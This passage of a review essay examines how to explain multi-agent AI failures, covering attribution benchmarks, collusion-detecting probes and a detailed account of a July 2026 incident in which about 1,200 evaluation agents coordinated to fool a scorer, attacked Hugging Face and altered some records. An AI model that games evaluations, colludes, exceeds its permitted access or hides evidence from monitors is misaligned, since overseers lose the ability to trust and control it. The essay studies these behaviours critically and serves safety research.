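where $g_r$ is larger when more experts marked the step in place $r$, and $D^*$ is the sum for a perfect ranking. A step in second place thus counts for 63% of what it would count for in first. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on Magentic-One's logs, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking. On the generated teams' logs, it scored 0.80 against 0.42. Combining models from different companies usually worked better than running one model several times.

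From these results, In and colleagues conclude that the poor scores in earlier work came from flawed benchmarks, not from limits of the models. Their evidence that the labels are uncertain is strong, but this conclusion goes too far. The new measure gives partial credit, so a method can beat a random ranking and still usually miss the exact step. They also tested newer models than Zhang and colleagues did, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the scoring.

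The experts may also have disagreed less than the 56.1% implies, because they could mark as many steps as they liked. If all three marked the same main error in a log and each also marked a different minor one, three of the four marked steps would come from only one expert each.

Chen and colleagues found more agreement when they gave experts full records and a rule about who was responsible for catching errors, then asked them to name one responsible component and one decisive step. Before any discussion, agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps. The two studies measure agreement differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but they suggest that clear rules and complete records remove some but not all of the disagreement.

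Low scores therefore reflect two problems: the methods are weak, and the question is badly posed for some failures. Experts given full records agree with one another on the step far more than they agree with a method that finds 30% of their steps. Methods have also improved a great deal on the same labels in little more than a year, which couldn't have happened if the labels were mostly arbitrary. Nobody has measured how many failures have the second problem, but on those, a method that matched every label would only have learned its annotators' conventions.

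For the insurer, a ranked list of suspect steps with a reason for each would be more honest than a single verdict. The insurer could also make future verdicts less arbitrary by deciding in advance what each agent must check.

### Failures that lie between agents

Some failures have no single location because they arise in the exchange between agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used list of failure types. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), this taxonomy sorts 1,642 records from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. A language model labelled the records.

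*ToMAS* (2026) explains misalignment between agents as a failure to track, interpret or respond to what other agents know, intend or are supposed to do. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives frequencies from runs that it classified with the taxonomy, and puts this group at 32.3%. Its parts are less social than its name suggests:

| Failure mode | Share | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
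| An agent's actions contradict its stated reasoning | 13.2% | Mostly in one agent |
| An agent drifts from its task | 7.4% | Mostly in one agent |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Often between agents |
| An agent restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Often between agents |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% | Between agents |
| An agent withholds information | 0.8% | Between agents |

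The last column is an interpretation, not part of the taxonomy. On this reading, about 12% of the failures lie between agents, not 32%. The share could be higher, because failures of checking often involve two agents as well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced a confident probability because later stages never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. An engineer could blame the stage that supplied thin evidence or the stages that accepted it, and correcting either might have prevented the failure. In another of its cases, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared, although every message in such an exchange may look reasonable when read alone.

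*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) deals with this by allowing several labels for each failure, because several causes often interact. This method doesn't identify a single culprit, but it describes such cases better. The distinction also affects repairs. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone won't remove all these failures, since a badly organised group of capable members can still fail. For example, a more capable documents agent still couldn't use a fact that the intake agent never passed on. Cemri and colleagues' records come from the models of 2025 and earlier, so the balance between the failure modes may have changed.

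In the hardest cases, no agent makes a mistake. The three agents that accepted both conditions by majority but still refused the claim had each reasoned correctly from their own findings. If their disagreements were reasonable, the fault lies in the rule for combining their votes, which isn't a step in any agent's transcript. A method built for Who&When would still have to name an agent and a step, because the benchmark requires answers in that form. The insurer's engineers might then retrain agent 2 even though it wasn't at fault.

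## Methods that explain the group as a whole

Other methods try to describe the group directly instead of looking for one faulty agent and step. Some summarize what a whole team did. Others rerun the group with one thing changed, record what the agents believe about one another, or compare the internal states of several models. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on simulated robots, cars, poker players and committees.

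### Summaries of trained teams

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The resulting policies are inside trained networks, so the operator of a team of rescue robots can't look up why two of them left a fire to free a trapped person.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) extend a method they published in 2022 for centrally controlled teams, where one policy observes everything and chooses every agent's action. The 2022 method groups the team's small movements into larger units of behaviour, which it uses to answer questions about the team's behaviour. To explain when two robots do a task together, it sorts recorded situations by whether they did so. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure from logic, then finds the shortest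 formula that separates the two sets, and a template turns the formula into a sentence.

In a decentralised team, each robot has its own policy and observes only its surroundings, and the robots share no clock. The operator gets a separate list of completed tasks for each robot. The lists don't show whether robot 3 finished before robot 1 began, so merging them into a single sequence would mean making up an order.

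Boggess and colleagues avoid this with a Hasse diagram, in which an arrow from one task to another means that the first came before the second. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. Suppose three robots leave these logs:

- Robot 1 cleared some rubble, then freed the victim.
- Robot 2 freed the victim, working with robot 1.
- Robot 3 put out a fire.

The method takes one log at a time. From robot 1's log, it draws an arrow from a starting point to the rubble and another from the rubble to the victim. Robot 2's only task is already in the diagram, so the method adds robot 2 to it and draws an arrow to it from the start. Robot 3's log adds an arrow from the start to the fire. Finally, the method deletes the arrow that runs straight from the start to the victim, because the path through the rubble already implies it. This leaves

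$$\text{start} \to \text{rubble (1)} \to \text{victim (1, 2)}, \qquad \text{start} \to \text{fire (3)}.$$

The fire could have gone out before or after the rescue. The method handles such cases by answering with "must" where the order is known and "may" where it isn't:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 free the victim? | Both must take part, and a robot must clear the rubble. A robot may also need to put out the fire. |
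| Why don't they free the victim when the team has only cleared the rubble? | A robot may need to put out the fire. |
| What do the robots do after clearing the rubble? | They free the victim. They may also put out the fire. |

"Must" is too strong here, since we know only that the robots cleared the rubble first in the recorded runs. The answer would be the same if robot 1 always cleared the rubble first because it was nearer, even if the robots could have reached the victim without clearing anything. Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram preserves the order of tasks in every robot's log, but not that the order was necessary. The diagram also leaves out timing, routes and failed attempts, and it needs a cooperative team whose tasks have clear end points. It's easy to tell when a robot has freed the victim, but harder to tell when the insurer's cover agent has finished considering the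 cause.

The researchers tested the method in four simulated grid worlds, where agents rescued people, gathered food, delivered goods in a warehouse, or opened doors for one another. The largest teams had nine agents. The warehouse had the most tasks, 19, but only four robots. A diagram of one rescue by nine robots had 8 points on average, compared with 534 for a method that draws a separate graph for each agent.

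That comparison makes the diagrams look better than they are, since each diagram covers only one run and the graphs cover 100. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram when people want to know what a team usually does, but all 100 runs of the nine-robot rescue produced different diagrams, with about 800 points in total. The warehouse was worse in another way, because the answer to a "when" question there contained 153 conditions, all of them "may" conditions.

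People did better with these explanations in two small studies, whose participants came from university mailing lists. In the first, 20 people correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions with the diagram method's summaries, shown as tables of assignments and ordering rules, and 3.1 with the separate graphs. They rated the summaries higher only on completeness. In the second, 21 people used the "when", "why not" and "what" answers to predict what robots would do. For all three kinds of question, they were right significantly more often than with merged explanations of the single agents. They also rated the new answers higher on understanding, trust and five other scales.

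These studies provide some measured evidence that agent-level explanations don't combine into a good explanation of the team. People who got agent-level explanations side by side, or merged into one, understood the team less well. But part of the disadvantage in the second study arose because the merged explanations had no way to express "may".

### Asking a simulator what would have happened

To find out whether the rubble mattered, someone has to run the rescue again without it. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model do this for road traffic. Their system, AXIS, starts with a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" and a text description of what the vehicles did. The model can then put four kinds of query to a driving simulator:

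- add a vehicle with a given start and destination
- remove a vehicle
- make a vehicle carry out a different manoeuvre from a given moment
- look up what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

After a change, the simulator reruns the scene and the other vehicles react to the change. The language model reads the result, writes a provisional explanation and chooses its next query. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if it judges the information sufficient, and writes a final explanation from everything it has collected.

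In the models' simulations of the lane change, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1 didn't merge in front of it and when vehicle 1 was absent. Unlike a record of the order of events, these results are direct evidence that vehicle 1 caused the lane change, at least in the simulator.

The insurer could use the same queries, but since its other agents depend on the intake agent, it would have to change that agent's summary instead of removing the agent.

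Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten traffic scenes with up to five vehicles. In two scenes another driver behaved irrationally, and in three some vehicles were hidden from view. Five language models explained the scenes with and without the simulator. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, not people, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 against the researchers' own account of the scene. Claude then used the explanation to predict a vehicle's destination and next action, choosing from four options each time.

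| Model | Correctness, without → with simulator | Destination predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| No explanation | – | 56% | 53% |

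Every model's correctness was higher with the simulator, but the comparison was uneven. With the simulator, a model wrote a new explanation in each round, for about five rounds on average, and the researchers reported the explanation with the best combined score for correctness and preference. Without it, the model had one attempt. Picking the best of five would raise the score even if the simulator contributed nothing.

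The predictions are better evidence because the selection did not use them. Predictions of the destination improved for four models, while predictions of the next action improved for two and got worse for three. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers.

An explanation can also be unsound even when the rerun behind it is sound. Llama sometimes removed a vehicle it hadn't tested before and then based its explanation only on that result, leaving out the results of earlier rounds. A careful user would want the list of reruns as well as the summary.

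The main assumption is that a simulator exists and contains the agents' real policies. A system of language models can serve as its own simulator, but someone has to imitate everything outside it, such as websites and customers, and repeat each rerun because the models' answers vary. Reruns also helped little when Chen and colleagues used them to find the faulty step in failed runs. Gyevnár and colleagues say it's unclear how well AXIS would work with many more agents. AXIS also explains why one vehicle acted as it did among the others, so explaining a traffic jam would take further work.

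### Comparing what agents say, believe and do

Reruns can show that one agent's output affected another's, but not what the agents expected of each other. Suppose the cover agent lets a doubtful claim through because it assumes the documents agent will catch any problem. This assumption might never appear in the cover agent's transcript. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes agents write such beliefs down.

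TriEx keeps three aligned records of each decision. Before acting, an agent writes a short reason and fills in a form that commits it to an action and to specific claims about the situation. It also keeps a profile of every other agent, scoring each from 0 to 1 on five traits, and updates the profiles as it watches them act. Afterwards, a language model and a rule-based program separately audit the decision, comparing it with facts that the environment can calculate.

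The researchers used poker, where those facts include the odds of winning a hand. Six language models made 2,427 decisions while playing against one another and against five simple programs with fixed styles, such as one that raises constantly. In the audits, an explanation counted as "rationalised" if it contradicted the action or the odds, gave an implausible reason, or left out a belief that mattered.

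| Decisions | Number | Rationalised, according to the language model | Rationalised, according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| After three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| After four | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| After five | 192 | 65% | 39% |
| Low-risk actions | 2,149 | 38% | 11% |
| High-risk actions | 278 | 77% | 100% |

In both audits, explanations got worse when there was more to take into account. The rates also varied by player, from 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 55% for GPT-4.1-mini in the language-model audit. The 100% rate for high-risk actions is suspicious, because a check that flags all of them probably counts the risk itself as part of what makes an explanation bad.

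The audit mostly measures whether the explanation, the action and the facts are consistent with each other, so these results are only a loose measure of faithfulness. If a player misjudges the odds, sincerely reports that estimate and bets on it, the explanation is faithful even though the decision is bad. The audit could still flag it for contradicting the actual odds.

Another of the experiments comes closer to testing causes. Wang and colleagues changed one number in a player's profile of an opponent, left everything else alone and let the player decide again. The change was large enough to move a score of 0.5 to about 0.92 or 0.08. It altered about a quarter of the decisions, and in almost 90% of cases the shift was in the expected direction. The recorded beliefs therefore influence what the agents do. This is not very surprising, because the profiles are part of the text the agent reads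 before it acts, but it means an investigator can treat the profiles as possible causes and test them.

The models' profiles soon ranked opponents' aggressiveness in the right order. But they disagreed on risk tolerance, even though the models had watched the same games, apparently because each model interpreted the term differently. This weakness matters for any attempt to combine records from several agents, because two agents at the insurer could both record "high risk" for a claim but use the term in different senses.

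TriEx assumes that developers can change the agents' instructions and log everything, and it loses any information that doesn't fit its form. It also explains only single moves, such as why a poker player folded. Nobody has to explain why the hand ended as it did, and poker players don't make joint decisions.

### Looking inside several models at once

Lee and colleagues propose "mechanism cards" to explain group failures from inside the models. The cards would identify the components responsible, map how information passed between the agents, and predict when the failure would happen again. They remain a proposal, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that making them for large groups would take a lot of computing power. Researchers who have results have mostly studied the narrower question of whether some members of a group are secretly working together against its task.

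Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, train a probe to recognise colluding agents from their internal states, run it on every agent and combine the scores to judge whether the group is colluding. Transcripts alone can miss collusion. In one set of simulations where nobody had instructed the agents to collude, the transcripts mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. However, probes trained on agents that were instructed to collude generalised only partly to agents that colluded without instructions.

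Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, compare the agents with one another. They use the Jacobian lens to read a list of words from each agent's internal state, and look for words that one pair of agents shares and the others lack. For agents $i$ and $j$ in a group of $N$, the score for a word $c$ is

$$r_{ij,c} = \Big[\,g_{ij,c} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k \neq i,j}\big(g_{ik,c} + g_{jk,c}\big)\Big]_+ .$$

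In the simplest version, $g_{ij,c}$ is 1 if the word is on both agents' lists and 0 otherwise. The plus sign means that negative results count as 0. In a group of four, a word that only agents 1 and 2 share scores 1 for that pair. If agent 3 has it too, the score falls to $1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(1+1) = 0.5$. If all four have it, the score is 0, so ordinary teamwork, in which every agent has the task in mind, doesn't count.

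In one experiment, four agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and two of them had private instructions to collude. In 35 of 50 runs, the colluding pair shared a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse that neither honest agent had. In runs without collusion, some pair shared such a word that the other two agents lacked in 4 of 50. Whether two agents share a word cannot be determined by examining either one alone, so this is one of the few internal measurements that concern a group.

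The method requires that all the agents run on the same model, that the investigator has access to the model's internals, and that honest agents have the same role. An insurer's agents have different roles by design, so they don't meet the last requirement. When Molinari and Bettineschi tried scenarios with differing roles and only one observation per agent, their full detector did no better than guessing. Honest agents in similar roles also share words, so shared words alone don't show that agents are dishonest.

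A more basic problem is that, in most of these studies, the colluding agents had all been told to collude and the honest ones hadn't, so a detector might simply recognise the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this with simulated committees of three to eight agents, which talked for four rounds and then voted. They added agents that were given the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse, and these agents did refuse.

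Their measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluder gets a higher score than a randomly chosen agent from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' published recipe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. A probe whose training data included refusers scored 1.00, but it fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, so its score had depended mostly on the prompt.

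However, some trace of the decision remained. Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents the instruction and let them choose whether to follow it. A probe trained on these choices still reached 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers without the instruction. The probe was a weak alarm, catching 45% of attempts when allowed to flag 1% of non-colluding groups.

The same doubt applies to the words shared within Molinari and Bettineschi's pairs, since both members of a pair had read similar instructions. The instructions are less likely to explain words for remorse, because an instruction to collude would probably not mention it. Before replying, 51 of 100 colluders had a word for remorse on their lists, compared with 3 when the same agents had honest instructions.

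Even a perfect detector would give only part of a system-level explanation. If two of the insurer's agents had conspired to refuse the claim, that would be the most important thing to tell the household, but without a conspiracy, the detector would not explain why the system refused the claim.

### Group size, understanding and faithfulness

The largest groups in these tests are about the size of the insurance systems at Allianz and Suncorp, but far smaller than the groups in two incidents that Molinari and Bettineschi cite. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, and 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on an evaluation that September.

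| Method | Most agents tested | Did people understand better? | Check on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boggess and colleagues: diagrams and queries | 9 | Yes, in two small studies | Proof that each agent's order of tasks is right |
| Gyevnár and colleagues: simulator queries | 5 | No test on people | Reruns, plus a language model's comparison with the researchers' account |
| Wang and colleagues: aligned records | 11, including 5 simple programs | No test on people | Audits, plus reruns with altered beliefs |
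| Molinari and Bettineschi: shared words | 4 | No test on people | Comparison with honest groups |
| Mohsin and Rahman: probes | 8 | No test on people | Comparison with agents who refused |

Some steps scale to large groups better than others. A computer can check all 719,400 pairs in a group of 1,200. Mohsin and Rahman also find the most suspicious subgroup of any size by ranking the agents' scores, without trying every combination. Summaries for people are more likely to fail as groups grow. With only nine robots, every run already produced a different diagram, and in the worst case the work of finding the shortest formula roughly triples with each added condition.

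An explanation can pass one of the table's two tests and fail the other. Someone who learns that the robots "must" clear the rubble first may predict their behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about why they do it. Conversely, the 153 conditions in the warehouse answer correctly record what cannot be determined from the logs, but no operator could use them. An insurer could also ask its agents why they refused a claim, but it would need to apply both tests to their answers too. Only Boggess and colleagues measured people's understanding, and the proof that accompanies their studies covers the order of tasks, not the reasons for it.

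## An investigation of what about 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The largest group in those tests had 11 members. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers tried to explain the actions of about 1,200 agents in a real incident.

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and intended each agent to work alone. From July 8, some of them communicated through a shared message board. About 1,200 had used it by July 13, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

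Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on August 26, 2026. Both organizations are AI safety nonprofits, and METR evaluates advanced AI systems. The researchers had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models and instructions involved, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the benchmark's role. Most of these questions require a system-level explanation, in this case of a group that nobody had planned.

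### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the full set came to more than 70,000 messages and files once pieced together.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The following rough estimate of the reading time isn't in the investigators' report. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only a million tokens, reading them all once would take 65,000 hours, or more than ten years for three people reading 40 hours a week.

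Reading the messages would take much less time. There were about 63,000, not counting files, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need about 175 hours. But a typical message was a string of abbreviations and agents' names, which the investigators found hard to interpret without knowing what the writer had been doing. That information was in the transcripts.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to "analysis agents" that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied free credits for its models, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. The analysis agents went through the full set of transcripts twelve times, looking each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. They wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many messages and selected passages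 themselves.

Much of the explanation depended on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The insurer's engineers would also need such a record of which output reached which agent. To check how complete the record was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it, because many had gaps. The first claim is slightly too strong, because one miss in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true share just below 95%.

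The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators found moments when an agent had seen a clock and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, which makes this test easier than the real task. Still, the investigators could put most events in order, which Boggess and colleagues couldn't do for robots without a shared clock.

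A partial record would have produced a wrong account of the group. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The investigators kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" on the board and took it for a phase of some large project. On the third visit, with a fuller set of transcripts, they learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had organised much of the work.

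### What the investigation could explain

Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out a way to get the answers to their tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got an answer and reject this method. Over the next few days, they worked together largely to learn about the scorer or find ways to fool it. They turned to Hugging Face on July 11, hoping to find clues there.

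OpenAI hadn't used any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers. Their false belief that it had is the most useful part of the explanation, because it accounts for why they attacked Hugging Face even though they already had what they needed to pass. Despite the group's size, its decision can be described fairly simply, because most of its members wanted the same thing and shared this belief.

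The organiser, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. But the main coordinators of the attack were other agents, so who directed whom had changed between July 9 and July 11.

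Tracing also let the investigators distinguish copying from independent invention. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the board's top level had become too crowded, apparently without knowing about the first mailbox. The next morning another mailbox appeared, and within minutes a different agent inspected it and copied the design. A count of mailboxes would have shown that they became more common, but not whether agents were copying each other.

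Naming a single agent or step cannot replace this account. Correcting the step in which one agent founded the message board probably wouldn't have kept the agents apart, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Yet the founder might be labeled as the cause in a benchmark for failure attribution.

### How good is the evidence for a shared motive?

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had analysis agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Each transcript could receive several labels.

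| Motive the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

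The analysis agents judged that the main motive was the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other runs' records for about 30. Earlier reporting, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, had described the goal as stealing solutions. The new account shifts the emphasis more than it refutes that explanation, since 89 agents did express interest in solutions or records.

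The numbers fit less well with another of Wijk and colleagues' explanations, that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers. Only 21 agents received that label. There is good evidence that agents helped each other elsewhere on the board, where some accepted a high risk of failing their own task to get information for the others. There is less evidence that this inclination led agents to join the attack.

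The traced messages can explain why agents switched on July 11, unlike a motive they had held since July 9. One agent announced a breakthrough against Hugging Face, another reproduced it and shared the result, and hundreds then left other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Only a quarter of the sample mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most of the switch doesn't look like obedience to a coordinator.

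These findings rely on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, which may leave out or misstate what drove them. The investigators also had no time to check the labels carefully. The shared motive is likely, but nobody has tested it by changing the belief that supposedly caused the attack. A better test would be to run a similar group again, tell the agents that the scorer checks only the answer, and see whether any still attack. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and, by its own account, closed even to its own researchers.

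### What stayed unknown

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. No agent had mentioned an approaching deadline shared by many of them, so the investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

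Activity fell sharply after that. If the investigators are right, the agents did not decide to stop, although a graph of messages per hour alone might suggest that the group had lost interest. Logs from the system that ran the agents might settle the question, so the uncertainty may be due more to missing records than to the group's complexity.

A larger gap is that the investigation did not explain how training produced the behaviour. One researcher at OpenAI noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from agents they had no reason to obey. The agreed scope excluded this question, as well as whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The account therefore starts with agents already willing to cheat and cooperate, much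 as a full account of the insurer's cover agent would start with a summary that agent had been given.

### When AI agents do the explaining

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. False alarms like these do little harm because a person can read ten passages, but missed cases are worse because the search returns nothing for a person to check.

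The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading. In one case, an agent described a malicious change in harmless-sounding terms, and the analysis agent did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk said the AI analysis was above all "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

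This fault is especially damaging when the subject is a group. Agents on the board often justified their actions by citing what the others were doing or had agreed to. An analyst that accepts each agent's viewpoint in turn can produce an account in which every agent had permission and nobody was responsible. Wijk and colleagues also worry that the summaries made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

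The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis, had deliberately deceived them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have. The only other model they name as an analyst, GPT-5.6 Terra, is also OpenAI's. Mixing models from different companies helped in the tests by In and colleagues, so giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share them.

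The data was incomplete because agents sometimes communicated through other channels and most transcripts lacked some of the agents' activity. The agents had also altered some of the records, apparently only in small tests, though the investigators couldn't rule out alterations they had missed.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They also say the work would have been impossible in the time available without those agents, which is hard to dispute given 65,000 hours of reading. Greenblatt said on X in August that the outputs were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and that good ways of overseeing many agents working together were lacking (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

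These faults leave the sequence of events much better supported than the agents' motives. Anyone with the data can check a particular line in a transcript to see who wrote a message and roughly when. But claims about what hundreds of agents wanted depend on an AI's reading of passages that people mostly haven't seen.

### The dispute over access

The Indian Express objects that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the inquiry to one week and let the researchers in for only a few days. The inquiry formally covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. OpenAI's own 38-page report, published at the same time, covers the full two months of the episode in less depth.

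METR itself had set a higher standard. In July, before the investigation began, it proposed what outside researchers should be able to do after a serious incident, and The Decoder summarises the proposal:

| METR's proposal in July | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with some gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
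| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than a hundred passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

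METR (2025) worked under similar terms when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an earlier model, gpt-oss-120b. It was under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The 2026 investigators could at least describe the terms and scope of their investigation in general and publish a statement on whether the redactions mattered.

In their defence, Wijk and colleagues point out that they took no payment beyond the credits, and that OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data when they asked. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Unusually, they admit that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Their candour is to their credit, but readers can't tell which passages these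 concerns changed.

The critics are right about the questions that matter most for preventing another incident, because nobody outside OpenAI could test why the agents behaved as they did without the model or the training data. More time would also have helped, since each return visit corrected or added to the account. But better terms would not have shortened the transcripts or stopped the analysis agents from accepting claims too readily. An investigator with unlimited access to OpenAI would still have needed AI to read most of the material.

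METR's later work has focused on the records and on monitoring systems. On October 6, METR argued that companies should protect the tools for observing AI systems as critical to security, because these systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities.

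The argument about access resumed in November, when OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones reports that many AI researchers thought the terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information from it and choose which employees Apollo may interview.

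## Whether the logic of a joint decision can exceed human comprehension

The July investigators were short of time, records and access. With more of each they might have explained much more, so the gaps in their account don't show that the group's behaviour was beyond human understanding. People who call a joint decision incomprehensible may mean that nobody has understood it so far, that nobody could in the time available, or that nobody ever could.

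Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines two kinds of opacity that help separate these claims. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the ones that bear on whether to trust the result. It is "essentially" opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

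Many joint decisions, including the insurer's refusal, are opaque for now, but this can change quickly. PHASEONE puzzled the July investigators for two visits, until they received a fuller set of transcripts.

People also sometimes have too little time to understand a decision. For example, reading the July transcripts once would have taken three people more than ten years. But this limit depends on the deadline and the amount of material, and the three findings about the household's garage take only a minute to read.

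The claim that nobody could ever understand a decision is much harder to support. Humphreys argues that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because no person can examine and justify every step of the calculation, and no group of people could "in practice" reproduce or understand it. That is true, but whether an unchecked step matters depends on the question being asked. A weather forecast involves more arithmetic than anyone could check, and a forecaster can still correctly explain that rain is coming because a front is moving in.

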